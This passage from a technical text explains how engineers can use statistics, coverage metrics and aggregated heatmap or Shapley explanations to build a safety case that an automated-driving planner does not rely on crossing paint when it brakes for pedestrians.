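A frame can look clean because the explanation or its reader missed the reliance. If the procedure flags each case with probability $s$, the detection sensitivity, a random sample produces a flag with probability $ps$ instead of $p$. The limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

With 665 effective frames, a sensitivity of 50% doubles the limit from 0.45% to 0.9%. Engineers have to measure sensitivity in the same unit they count. A reader who misses paint in one frame may notice it in the next, so sensitivity can be higher per drive than per frame.

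The sensitivity is an estimate. If readers flag 16 of 20 planner copies that contain a planted shortcut, the observed sensitivity is 80%, but at 95% confidence the true sensitivity could be as low as 60%. Using 60% gives a limit of 0.75%. The combined result holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

More drives make up for low sensitivity only if each new case is a new chance to notice the shortcut. Some misses are systematic. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, for example, heatmaps hardly revealed blurred backgrounds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the heatmaps cannot show this cue at all. Then the probability of a clean campaign is at least 20%, no matter how often the planner relies on the cue, and more drives cannot lower it to 5%. The engineers would need another kind of test, such as editing randomly chosen frames.

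### From the test mix to real exposure

A campaign also has to represent the driving that the claim is about. In Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, the quantity of interest is the probability that a vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation:

$$\text{pfs} = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if scenario $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ describes how often $x$ occurs in operation. The same formula works for reliance on paint. If engineers divide the domain into conditions, or strata, the formula becomes a weighted sum, $p = \sum_h w_h p_h$, where $w_h$ is the exposure to condition $h$ and $p_h$ is the rate of reliance in it.

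Suppose the 200 drives were all clean and independent, and each took place in one of three conditions. The rates below are shares of drives in which the planner relies on paint at least once:

| Condition | Test drives | Limit for this condition | Share of real drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 150 | 2.0% | 60% |
| Rain | 49 | 5.9% | 38% |
| Low sun on wet asphalt | 1 | 95% | 2% |

Weighting the three limits by exposure and adding them gives 5.3%. That is too pessimistic, because a clean campaign would be extremely unlikely if all three rates were at their limits. The engineers should look for the worst combination that still has a 5% chance of producing 200 clean drives. That combination is no reliance on dry roads, reliance in 4.0% of drives in rain and reliance in 63% of drives in low sun. The overall limit is therefore 0.38 × 4.0% + 0.02 × 63%, or about 2.8%, nearly twice the 1.5%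 they would get by ignoring the mix.

Almost half of this limit comes from low sun on wet asphalt, which makes up 2% of real driving. Twenty more clean drives in that condition would lower the limit to 2.3%, while twenty more on dry roads would leave it at 2.8%. The limit is also sensitive to the exposure figures, and rises to 4.2% if low sun on wet asphalt accounts for 4% of real drives and rain for 36%.

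Before a vehicle goes on sale, no one has exposure figures from its own operation. In *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024) instead take the distributions of scenario parameters from recorded trajectories. Engineers can add weather records and traffic counts, but any error in these sources carries over to the limit.

### Estimating the share of unseen strategies

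So far, the engineers have been looking for a cue that they can name. They may also want to know how much of the planner's behavior follows strategies that have not yet appeared in the sample. Suppose they take one braking event from each of the 200 drives and sort the events by strategy, using clusters of heatmaps or named features:

| Strategy | Drives |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road | 96 |
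| Car ahead slowing down | 61 |
| Red light | 28 |
| Crossing paint | 7 |
| Shadow on the road | 2 |
| Six other strategies, once each | 6 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is the number of strategies seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the sample size:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%$$

About 3% of future braking events should thus follow a strategy that is missing from the table. For six of the 200 drives, the strategy appears in none of the other 199. Each of those six would have introduced a new strategy if it had come last, so the next drive has roughly a 6 in 200 chance of introducing one.

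*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) defines the missing mass as the total probability of all types absent from the sample. A type with probability $p$ is absent with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected missing mass is $\sum p(1-p)^n$. The expected value of the Good-Turing estimate is $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is too high by at most $1/n$, or half a percentage point here.

The method also corrects the shares of strategies that did appear. In the general form given in *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a work on analyzing sentences, a type seen $r$ times gets the adjusted count

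$$r^* = (r+1)\frac{f_{r+1}}{f_r}$$

where $f_r$ is the number of types seen $r$ times. One strategy in the table appeared twice, so the adjusted count for those seen once is 2 × 1/6 = 0.33. Together, the six account for about 1% of braking events, not the 3% that they take up in the sample. The formula is reliable when the numbers of types are large, and a single strategy seen twice is a weak basis. The estimate of the unseen share is rough as well, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

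The list can be incomplete even when the estimate is zero. Every observed strategy might have appeared at least twice in 200 drives, yet a strategy that occurs in 1% of drives has a 13% chance of not appearing in any of them.

If the engineers counted frames instead of drives, a strategy from a single encounter might be counted 20 times, once for each of 20 consecutive, near-duplicate frames. Hardly any strategies would then have a count of one, so the estimate of how much was missing would be falsely close to zero.

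The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides strategies. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to states with too few examples and applies it to data from wearable motion sensors. States were first defined by activity alone, such as walking. Adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement raised the number of states from 14 to 78 and increased the share of data in states with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was about the same for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

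Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the method is general, but the 95% may mostly reflect the choice of states, since any dataset will approach 100% if the states are fine enough. They also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give states that never appeared a probability of zero. Engineers who apply the estimate to a planner should settle the rules for separating strategies before they count, since merging a few rare clusters would make the unseen share look smaller.

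*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software testing with automatically generated inputs, as an upper limit on the remaining risk when no input has exposed an error. The first input to expose an error would also be the first of a new type, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it is of a new type. For a planner, this limit holds only if the explanations put a dangerous strategy in its own group. If reliance on paint looks the same as a response to the pedestrian, that reliance will not count as new.

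### Published estimates of mileage and scenario completeness

Researchers use the same arithmetic to calculate how far a vehicle must drive to demonstrate its safety. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 422 million miles without a failure (3 divided by the rate), and the paper's safety factor of 2 doubles this to 844 million. If the 200 example drives covered 10 miles each without a failure, they would show only that the failure rate is below one per 667 miles, at the same confidence.

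Explanations could reduce the mileage needed, because they can reveal that the model relies on crossing paint even in drives without a crash. This reliance can cause a crash only when a pedestrian is away from a crossing, so a manufacturer could tolerate a higher rate of reliance than of crashes. But the engineers would then need separate data to estimate how often the reliance coincides with such a pedestrian.

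Scenario completeness is a separate problem. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask when a list of traffic scenario types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, is complete enough to stop collecting data. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like filling an album with randomly drawn stickers. They add one hypothetical unseen type to the known ones, give it a small probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. The table shows how many samples they needed to see all types with 95% probability, for two lists of city scenarios:

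| Probability of the unseen type | 6 known types | 30 known types | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,063 | 46,007 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,988 | 47,876 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,330 | 299,600 | 300,000 |

The rule of three reproduces most of these results, because the rarest type takes by far the longest to appear. The exceptions are the first two figures for the list of 30, because that list includes known types with probabilities down to 0.01%, and the simulation must run until these appear as well. Engineers checking for one particular unseen type could ignore these known types, but a list with many very rare types suggests that others may be missing.

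Hauer and colleagues also apply the result to a fictional list of 45 highway types based on 50,000 samples. Ruling out an unseen type that has a 0.01% probability of occurring requires 46,561 samples at 99% confidence, so they call the list complete at that level. Ruling out a type ten times as rare would require 512,982.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on drone recordings of German highways, using a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories. For an unseen category with a probability of 0.1%, the analysis required 3,853 samples with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The training set had 9,841 scenes, enough for 64 categories but not for 128 or 253.

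The jump probably comes from categories that contain a single scene. Such a category has an estimated probability of 1 in 9,841, and three times 9,841 is 29,523, which is close to the requirement for 128 categories. Clusters of explanations should behave the same way, so a finer catalog of strategies needs more drives.

However, the probabilities in this study are not exposures, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes were about equally common, which they are not on a real highway. They also ran 100,000 simulations, although their precision formula required trillions, and they describe the results as approximations.

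Both studies assume independent samples from the right domain. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenario types that occur in the mountains.

Old recordings can't fully replace the many new drives needed to test a retrained planner. Engineers can compute new explanations on the old frames, but if the new planner brakes earlier, the frames after that point would have been different. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that a recording may be a good test of one system and irrelevant to another. Frames that engineers used to find and remove a shortcut are also poor evidence that the removal worked elsewhere.

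### Targeted drives and simulation

Engineers can reach rare conditions faster by scheduling drives for them. Suppose low sun on wet asphalt occurs in 1 drive in 1,000. The chance that 200 ordinary drives will not include it is 82%. If the engineers schedule 100 of the 200 drives for this condition and all are clean, the rate of reliance in it is at most 3%. The condition then contributes at most 0.001 × 3%, or 0.003%, to the rate over all drives. Ordinary sampling would need 100,000 clean drives to reach the same limit. But only 100 drives remain for all other conditions, so the limit for those doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

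When targeted drives do reveal reliance, the engineers have to weight each one down. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each result by the ratio of its real frequency to its frequency in the test, $q(x)$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

The targeted condition makes up 0.1% of real driving and 50% of the 200 test drives, so each of its drives has a weight of 0.002. If the planner relies on paint in 10 of the 100 targeted drives, the estimated rate of reliance is 10 × 0.002/200, or 0.01% of all drives. If the condition is ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the correct figure is 0.1%. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods of this kind typically require fully specified prior assumptions, detailed data or validated simulation models. These methods also don't help with a condition that no one has thought to target.

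Looking for difficult scenarios can uncover many faults without making the vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults may reduce risk less than removing a few common ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is better in every case. The number of faults found by a targeted search is also a poor measure of how often those faults occur in real driving.

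Simulation makes extra samples easier to get, which helps when the target is strict. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) presents a method by the company exida. For a common highway scenario in which a vehicle cuts in, the method uses a target of 2 failures per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, a road test would need 150 million hours without a failure to support this target. The method instead draws speeds, distances and other variables at random and calculates the resulting injuries with a physical model.

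Over the full range of conditions, exida could not reject the hypothesis that the automated system was no better than human drivers. With limits on the most dangerous variables, it could reject that hypothesis, with a p-value below $10^{-34}$. The p-value reflects how many simulations the company ran and does not measure how well it knew the input distributions. It based those distributions on experience because carmakers had not released their fleet data for publication.

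A simulated test of the example planner would also assume that the planner treats rendered images like camera images. If the simulator leaves out the reflections that make the planner rely on paint, every simulated drive will be clean. Engineers can check the assumption with pairs of real and simulated drives that match in all recorded conditions. If 30,000 simulated drives are clean, the simulated rate is at most 0.01%. But if the planner behaves the same way in both drives of 100 matched pairs, the engineers can rule out only disagreement rates above 3%, so the limit for real driving is still about 3%. To lower it, they need more real drives or a separate argument that the simulator reproduces everything the planner responds to.

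## Covering the domain's conditions and covering the model's behavior

A coverage figure is meaningful only if engineers state what it covers. Coverage of conditions is the share of listed driving conditions that the test drives include, and coverage of behavior is the share of the planner's ways of responding that the drives trigger. Test drives can cover every listed condition and still miss a way of responding, because people write the list in terms such as rain and night, while the planner may respond to something that isn't on it.

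### How a taxonomy divides the domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for describing an ODD, divides conditions into three branches. Scenery elements have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. Dynamic elements are the moving parts of the scene, such as other traffic. Each branch has finer levels; under scenery, for example, lane markings can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent.

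When a manufacturer lists a broad attribute in an ODD, the ODD also includes everything below that attribute. An ODD that lists rainfall without a limit includes heavy rain, so the ODD for a system that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit, such as 2.5 millimeters per hour. The ISO standard requires engineers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyze coverage, but it does not provide basic test procedures for the attributes.

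ASAM (2025), a standards association for automotive development and testing, released OpenODD, a data model with machine-readable formats for describing an ODD, to make such comparisons easier to automate. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes linking every scenario in an ODD to the recorded data points that show it. Engineers could then check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias. Rabe has not yet evaluated the method on benchmark datasets.

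### Counting combinations of conditions

Engineers can include every condition on a list and still miss important combinations. Take an ODD with three attributes: the road is dry or wet, the sun is high or low, and there is a marked crossing or none. This gives eight combinations, but four drives are enough to include every pair of values:

| Drive | Road | Sun | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | High | None |
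| 2 | Dry | Low | Marked |
| 3 | Wet | High | Marked |
| 4 | Wet | Low | None |

There are three ways to choose two attributes, and each choice has four pairs of values, so there are 12 pairs in total. Each of the four drives contains three pairs, and no pair repeats, so pairwise coverage is 100%, but three-way coverage is only 50%.

One of the missing combinations is a marked crossing on a wet road in low sun, the only condition in which planner B from earlier sections relies on paint. The table includes drives with every pair of these three features, but no drive with all three, so planner B passes.

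Engineers rarely cover all combinations because the number grows so quickly. For ten attributes with four values each, and drives that each have one value per attribute, the counts are:

| What engineers count | Number to cover | Drives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 4 |
| Pairs | 720 | At least 16 |
| Triples | 7,680 | At least 64 |
| Complete combinations | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

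A related measure comes from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and add tags that describe relevant conditions. If $N_{tc}$ is the number of scenarios in category $c$ with tag $t$, and engineers want at least $n$ of each, the coverage is

$$\frac{\sum_{t,c} \min(N_{tc},\, n)}{n \times T \times C}$$

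where $T$ is the number of tags and $C$ the number of categories. For example, a database might contain 12 pedestrian scenarios in rain and 3 at night, and 10 cut-ins in rain and none at night. With $n = 1$, coverage is 3 out of 4, or 75%. With $n = 10$, it is (10 + 3 + 10 + 0)/40, or 57.5%. The minimum in the formula prevents the two extra pedestrian scenarios in rain from making up for the missing cut-ins at night. The measure still counts only pairs of one category and one tag, so it can reach 100% without a single scenario on a rainy night.

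De Gelder and colleagues applied it to more than 200,000 scenarios from HighD, a set of drone recordings from six locations on German highways. Each of their 18 tags appeared at least 10 times in each of 10 categories, which gives 100% coverage for $n = 10$. But the tags describe only the type, position, speed and movements of nearby vehicles, so the 100% does not apply to weather or light.

Conversely, they also checked how much of the recorded data the categories cover. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle matched a category, or there was no other vehicle. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would have raised the figure to 100%. This check can reveal a missing category, but engineers can also close a gap with a category so broad that it gives little information about what happened.

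Methods that cluster scenarios depend on the description in the same way. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that their coverage depends on how complete the chosen variables are.

### Covering continuous parameters

Speed and distance have infinitely many values, so engineers divide each range into intervals and test one value from each. Weissensteiner and Stettinger measure the coverage of a tested value by the probability of its interval. If $f$ is the probability density of the parameter, a value that represents the interval from $a$ to $b$ contributes

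$$\int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

For the example planner, the parameter could be how far ahead of the car a pedestrian steps into the road:

| Distance | Share of encounters | Value tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5% | None |
| 10–20 m | 25% | 16 m |
| 20–30 m | 40% | 25 m |
| 30–40 m | 30% | 34 m |

If the planner passes all three tests, coverage is 95%. The remaining 5% contains the closest and most dangerous encounters. A measure based only on probability gives these encounters the least weight, so engineers should add separate tests for severe cases.

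Weissensteiner and Stettinger could also reach 100% coverage with a single test at 25 meters by letting it represent the whole range. They therefore limit the variance within each interval, which is small if the tested value is close to the values it represents. They choose the tested values by using k-means clustering to look for the intervals with the lowest variance. On a range scaled from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, the variance is 0.083 for one interval and 0.00083 for each of ten equal intervals.

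They then combine the two criteria. In a simplified example, the coverage required at residual risk $r$, which they derive from the variance, is

$$1 - \frac{1}{250r + 10}$$

A residual risk of 0.02 requires 93.3% coverage, and a risk of 0.1 requires 97.1%. So coarser testing has to cover more of the range, and even very fine testing has to cover 90%. The formula illustrates how a manufacturer could set a limit, but it does not establish that 93.3% is safe.

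Weissensteiner and Stettinger tried the method on two scenarios at a recorded intersection, with distributions for speed, heading, sideways position and starting time. For the same target variance, using these distributions took 83.23% fewer test cases in one scenario and 75.89% fewer in the other than treating all values as equally likely. The reduction depends on accurate distributions, which they expect could change as more automated vehicles enter traffic.

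A low variance means the values in an interval are close together, but the planner may still respond to them differently. If it slows for a pedestrian at 16 meters but fails to slow at 12, the successful test still counts as covering the whole interval from 10 to 20 meters. Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that variance is a weak measure of risk. They also cite work on perception by Mori and colleagues, who found that some ways of dividing parameters cannot adequately support a safety argument.

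### The domain as the network represents it

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that finer taxonomies will not solve this problem. A person describes a domain by roads, weather and road users, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. The network can therefore treat two scenes from the same human category very differently, or two scenes from different categories alike. Ryan and McDermid warn that relying too heavily on the human description leads to false confidence.

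One of their examples is a picture of street art on a building, which an object detector labeled as a bus. Engineers could cover every road type and weather condition in a taxonomy without including such a wall. Another is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly reclassified her and lost information about her path each time.

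Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers start with the human description of the domain, then examine the trained network to find where its own domain differs. For each difference, the engineers would decide whether another part of the vehicle can control the risk, and retrain the network only if nothing else works better. They would also monitor for conditions difficult for the network, which may differ from those people find difficult, such as fog or rain.

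This position paper has no experiments and leaves open how feasible the approach is. The mismatch it describes is real, but engineers can't simply replace the human description, because regulators and drivers need to know where a vehicle may operate, and a list of activation patterns would not tell them.

### Covering combinations of important neurons

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests execute, and researchers have looked for something similar in neural networks. An early measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, object that this treats all neurons alike, whether or not they contribute to the output. Their own method, DeepImportance, uses attribution to decide which neurons to count:

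1. Apply layer-wise relevance propagation to the training inputs and add up each neuron's relevance.
2. Keep the neurons with the highest totals in one layer, usually the one before the output.
3. Cluster the activation values of each of these neurons, for example into low and high.
4. List all combinations of clusters across the neurons.
5. Count the combinations that at least one test input reaches, and divide by the total.

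If the example planner has one important neuron for pedestrians and one for crossing paint, each with a low and a high cluster, there are four combinations. Drives in which pedestrians and paint always appear together reach only low–low and high–high, so coverage is 50%. The two missing combinations are a pedestrian without paint and paint without a pedestrian.

Gerasimou and colleagues tested the method on Dave-2, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They measured coverage on 5,614 test images, then added copies of these images with noise either on random pixels or on the pixels most relevant to the output:

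| Important neurons | Original images | With noise on random pixels added | With noise on relevant pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| 8 | 7.8% | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Noise on relevant pixels raised coverage more than noise on random pixels, as the researchers intended. But noise on random pixels produced most of the same increase, and a noisy copy of a street scene is not a new traffic situation. An engineer could raise the score by adding thousands of such images and learn little about road conditions.

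The low percentages are also hard to interpret. In these experiments, six neurons produced between 64 and 486 combinations, so Dave-2 had more than 11 original images per combination, yet the images reached only 19.1% of the combinations. Some of the missing combinations may be impossible, because the activations of neurons that respond to related things rise and fall together. De Gelder and colleagues agree that 100% coverage should be achievable in practice, which DeepImportance does not guarantee.

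The older neuron measures did worse in some of the comparisons. Gerasimou and colleagues tested a small network that reads handwritten digits. When they added images with small changes designed to cause errors, neuron coverage stayed at 23.8%, while their own measure rose from 34.6% to between 37.9% and 43.2%. Another older measure was already at 100% on the original images, so it could not rise. Most of the other older measures did rise, however, and these comparisons come from the developers of a competing method.

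Because DeepImportance adds up relevance over the training data, it can also leave out a neuron that matters only in rare hazards. Engineers could instead select neurons by their highest relevance in any one frame, although this would select more noise.

### Covering a dataset with local explainers

Engineers can also ask how many recorded frames a small set of explanations accounts for. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, start with many simple models, or local explainers, that each imitate a complex model in the region around one data point. They then select a set $\gamma$ of at most $K$ explainers by solving

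$$\max_\gamma \ \text{Cov}(\gamma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Fid}(\gamma) \ge \varphi, \quad |\gamma| \le K$$

Here $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the number of data points that fall in the region of at least one chosen explainer. An explainer's fidelity is the share of points in its region for which it gives the same output as the model. $\text{Fid}(\gamma)$ is the lowest fidelity in the set, so a high-fidelity explainer cannot compensate for a low-fidelity one.

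For instance, engineers might have three candidate explainers for 100 frames:

| Explainer | Frames in its region | Frames it gets right | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| B | 40, of which 10 are also in A | 37 | 92.5% |
| C | 90, including all those in A | 72 | 80% |

With a required fidelity of 90% and at most two explainers, the best choice is A and B, which cover 80 frames. Lowering the requirement to 80% allows C, which covers 90 frames by itself but is wrong on 18 of them.

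Li, Cummings and Mintz tested the method on medical data. In one task, a model sorted people into four patterns of Parkinson's disease progression or a group without the disease. With a required fidelity of 90%, the selected explainers covered 40% to 50% of the data. Two kinds of decision tree that had to explain every case had a fidelity of about 70%. When the model only classified people as having the disease or not, the selected explainers did not outperform these trees.

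The uncovered part shows engineers where none of the selected explanations is reliable. For a planner, those frames would be a good place to look for unusual behavior. However, the method counts only points in the dataset. Li, Cummings and Mintz point out that computing coverage and fidelity over all possible inputs may be intractable or impossible.

### A shortcut in every cell

An explanation can be wrong even when coverage and fidelity are both high. Suppose the engineers divide their domain by weather (dry or rain), light (day or night) and road (city or suburb), and complete 25 drives in each of the eight combinations. On all of these drives, every pedestrian in the road is on a marked crossing, and the car never passes an empty crossing.

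On these drives, the planner could be following any of four rules. The last column gives the Shapley values for a scene with both a pedestrian and paint, with slowing scored as 1, not slowing as 0, and a scene with neither as the starting point:

| The planner slows for | Both present | Pedestrian only | Paint only | Neither | Shapley values with both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No | No | Pedestrian 1, paint 0 |
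| Paint | Yes | No | Yes | No | Pedestrian 0, paint 1 |
| Either one | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Pedestrian 0.5, paint 0.5 |
| Only both together | Yes | No | No | No | Pedestrian 0.5, paint 0.5 |

The drives contain only scenes with both a pedestrian and paint or with neither, and all four rules give the same outputs in those scenes. Another thousand drives in the same eight cells would not distinguish the rules if pedestrians and paint still appeared together. An explainer that predicts "slows if there is a pedestrian" and one that predicts "slows if there is paint" would each have 100% coverage and 100% fidelity.

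Attributions can help here because the planners compute their outputs differently, even on the recorded frames. A faithful attribution would distinguish a planner that uses only the pedestrian from one that uses only the paint. But a planner that slows for either one has the same Shapley values as a planner that needs both, even though only the first brakes for a person who steps out between parked cars, where there is no paint.

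The neuron measure from DeepImportance can reveal the gap if the planner represents pedestrians and paint with separate neurons, because coverage would then be 50%. If a single neuron responds to "pedestrian on a crossing", its low and high clusters both occur in the drives and coverage is 100%. Engineers therefore can't rely on this measure to find every pair of cues that always occur together in the data.

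### Separating the pedestrian from the paint

The eight-cell grid misses the shortcut because it does not list pedestrians and crossing paint as separate attributes. In ISO's taxonomy, pedestrians are dynamic elements, while paint is fixed in place and counts as scenery, so engineers who cover each branch separately can easily overlook the combination. If they add a yes-or-no attribute for each, the grid grows to 32 cells. The existing drives fill 16 of these, and pairwise coverage would be enough to reveal that two combinations are missing.

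The eight new cells with a pedestrian and no paint are the most urgent, because a planner that relies on paint fails there. In the eight cells with an empty crossing, slowing can be sensible, and a planner that needs both cues would not slow. Those scenes help identify the planner's rule but cannot show that it is safe. Sampling statistics determine how many independent encounters each cell needs.

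Engineers can fill the new cells in several ways:

- Edit recorded frames. The editing test already fills the cells with a pedestrian and no paint. Erasing the pedestrian instead leaves an empty crossing, and this edit needs a control too.
- Stage the scene. On a test track, a dummy can step into the road away from any crossing. This tests the braking itself over several seconds, but a failure does not identify the cue, since the dummy may simply have been harder to see.
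- Change only the marking. Engineers can run the same scene on the track with and without removable stripes, so that the pedestrian, the light and the background stay the same.

Crosswalk paint comes with other cues, such as a crossing sign and a lowered curb. A planner might slow for a pedestrian only if at least one of the three is present. If engineers erase the paint and leave the sign, the planner will still slow and seem to recognize the pedestrian.

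Pairwise coverage can also miss this planner's failure. The engineers could test a pedestrian with all three cues, with only paint, with only a sign and with only a lowered curb. These four scenes contain every combination of values for any two cues, and the planner slows in all of them. It fails only when all three cues are absent, so the engineers need to test that scene too.

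## Using aggregated explanations in a safety case

Engineers who have explained 200 drives still need a safety case to persuade someone else, such as a regulator, that the planner is safe enough for the road. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), the standard definitions of a safety case share three elements: a structured argument, the evidence that supports it, and the context in which it holds. Heatmaps are only evidence, so the engineers also have to write down how the heatmaps support their claim.

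Many engineers draw this argument as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support it, and a solution points to the evidence. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt any part of the tree. *E-LENS* (2025) uses the similar idea of "assurance weakeners" for gaps in the evidence and errors in the logic.

### An argument about crossing paint

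Suppose the engineers want to claim that, within the ODD, version 7 of the example planner does not depend on crossing paint when it brakes for pedestrians. The context for this claim is the ODD, the version number and the definition of "depend" from the editing test.

Clean frames can't prove "never", so the engineers add a tolerance. The planner may depend on paint in at most 1% of encounters with a pedestrian on a marked crossing. Their argument has five subclaims:

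| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: heatmaps highlight the paint whenever the planner depends on it | Editing tests on randomly chosen frames agree with the heatmaps | Removing the paint stops the braking in a frame whose heatmap showed only the pedestrian |
| Sensitivity: readers flag at least 80% of encounters in which the planner depends on paint | Readers examine planner copies with and without a planted shortcut, without knowing which is which | The planted cue was much bolder than worn paint |
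| Representativeness: the encounters match real driving, or the engineers have reweighted them | Exposure data and independent encounters | Eight of the ten encounters took place on one street |
| Coverage: the drives include every condition in which the planner might treat paint differently | Encounters in each relevant combination of conditions, and a search for conditions missing from the list | No encounter took place in low sun on wet asphalt |
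| Unchanged model: the vehicles run the planner that the engineers explained | Matching checksums for the network and its software, and the same camera settings | Engineers compressed the network for the car's computer after making the heatmaps |

The faithfulness subclaim needs tests of the planner, and surveys of whether people find the heatmaps convincing cannot replace them. In *2.8 Explainability*, a guidance page from the University of York, Omeiza and Kunze list suitable tests, such as changing the input or planting a known cue. They add that researchers in autonomous driving have mostly relied on user studies instead.

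The example campaign can't support the top claim. Even with perfect detection, a 1% limit requires roughly 300 clean encounters, and the campaign had only ten. The coverage defeater is also true. The engineers could drop low sun on wet asphalt from the claim, but the vehicle would then need a way to recognize and avoid that condition.

An argument that depends on five plausible subclaims can also be weaker than it looks. If each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. For that chance to reach 95%, each subclaim would need about a 99% chance of being true. These are the chances that the whole argument holds, and the planner might still be free of the shortcut even if the argument fails.

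Even a successful argument would be a small part of the safety case. A planner could ignore paint completely and still fail to brake for a child in dark clothing, so the claim that it brakes for pedestrians needs its own evidence.

### Three ways to use the heatmaps

The same heatmaps have different consequences depending on the role that the engineers give them:

| Use | If the heatmaps look clean | If the heatmaps highlight paint |
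|---|---|---|
| Direct support for the claim | Confidence rises, provided the five subclaims hold | Confidence falls |
| Source of defeaters and tests | The claim gains nothing | The engineers record a doubt and run an editing test |
| Supplement to performance statistics | The statistics remain the main evidence | The engineers report performance with and without paint separately |

### Direct support

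The best argument for direct support is that performance figures don't show why a planner succeeded. If engineers know that it brakes because it recognizes people, they have a reason to expect it to brake for people in places it has never seen. Every other kind of test evidence also comes from a limited sample, and a safety case only has to show acceptable risk, so it would be unfair to demand certainty only from explanations. The argument is strongest for a narrow domain, such as a shuttle route with 12 crossings, where engineers could examine every crossing in each permitted combination of weather and light.

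Ward and Habli (2020) support part of this reasoning in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They write that global explanations can help safety engineers reason about all possible future outcomes, while local explanations have a smaller role, such as predicting behavior in specific situations or analyzing a particular problem. Heatmaps from test drives are local explanations, even when there are 200,000 of them.

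Ward and Habli's worked example is a system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to make a diagnosis. Clinicians can follow these steps because they resemble normal practice. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, since the system's structure is itself the explanation.

A planner could have a similar structure, with one network that maps road users and another that decides from that map alone whether to brake. The braking network then couldn't use paint directly, even in conditions that nobody has driven in. But the first network might still rely on paint to recognize pedestrians, and leave a person off the map where there is no crossing. Ward and Habli acknowledge that the individual networks in the medical system remain unexplained.

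Atakishiyev and colleagues think explanations could benefit end-to-end driving, partly by making it easier for authorities to assess a system's overall safety. They also discuss an experiment by Cui and colleagues that comes close to using aggregated explanations as direct support for a safety case. A learned controller followed another car using five inputs: the distance between the cars and each car's forward and sideways speeds. The average Shapley values for the two sideways speeds were small, and Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that engineers can remove both inputs.

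In a safety case, an input's small average importance across frames isn't enough to justify removing it. Another car's sideways speed, for example, may hardly matter in ordinary following but provide the first warning when that car swerves. The engineers would need to test swerves before removing this input.

The general argument against direct support is that the engineers only know why the planner braked on the recorded drives, as planners A and B illustrated. Ward and Habli also cite work showing that even explanations optimized for fidelity can mislead users. Such an explanation may miss causal relationships, change greatly when the input changes slightly, or be only one of several very different explanations that are equally well supported.

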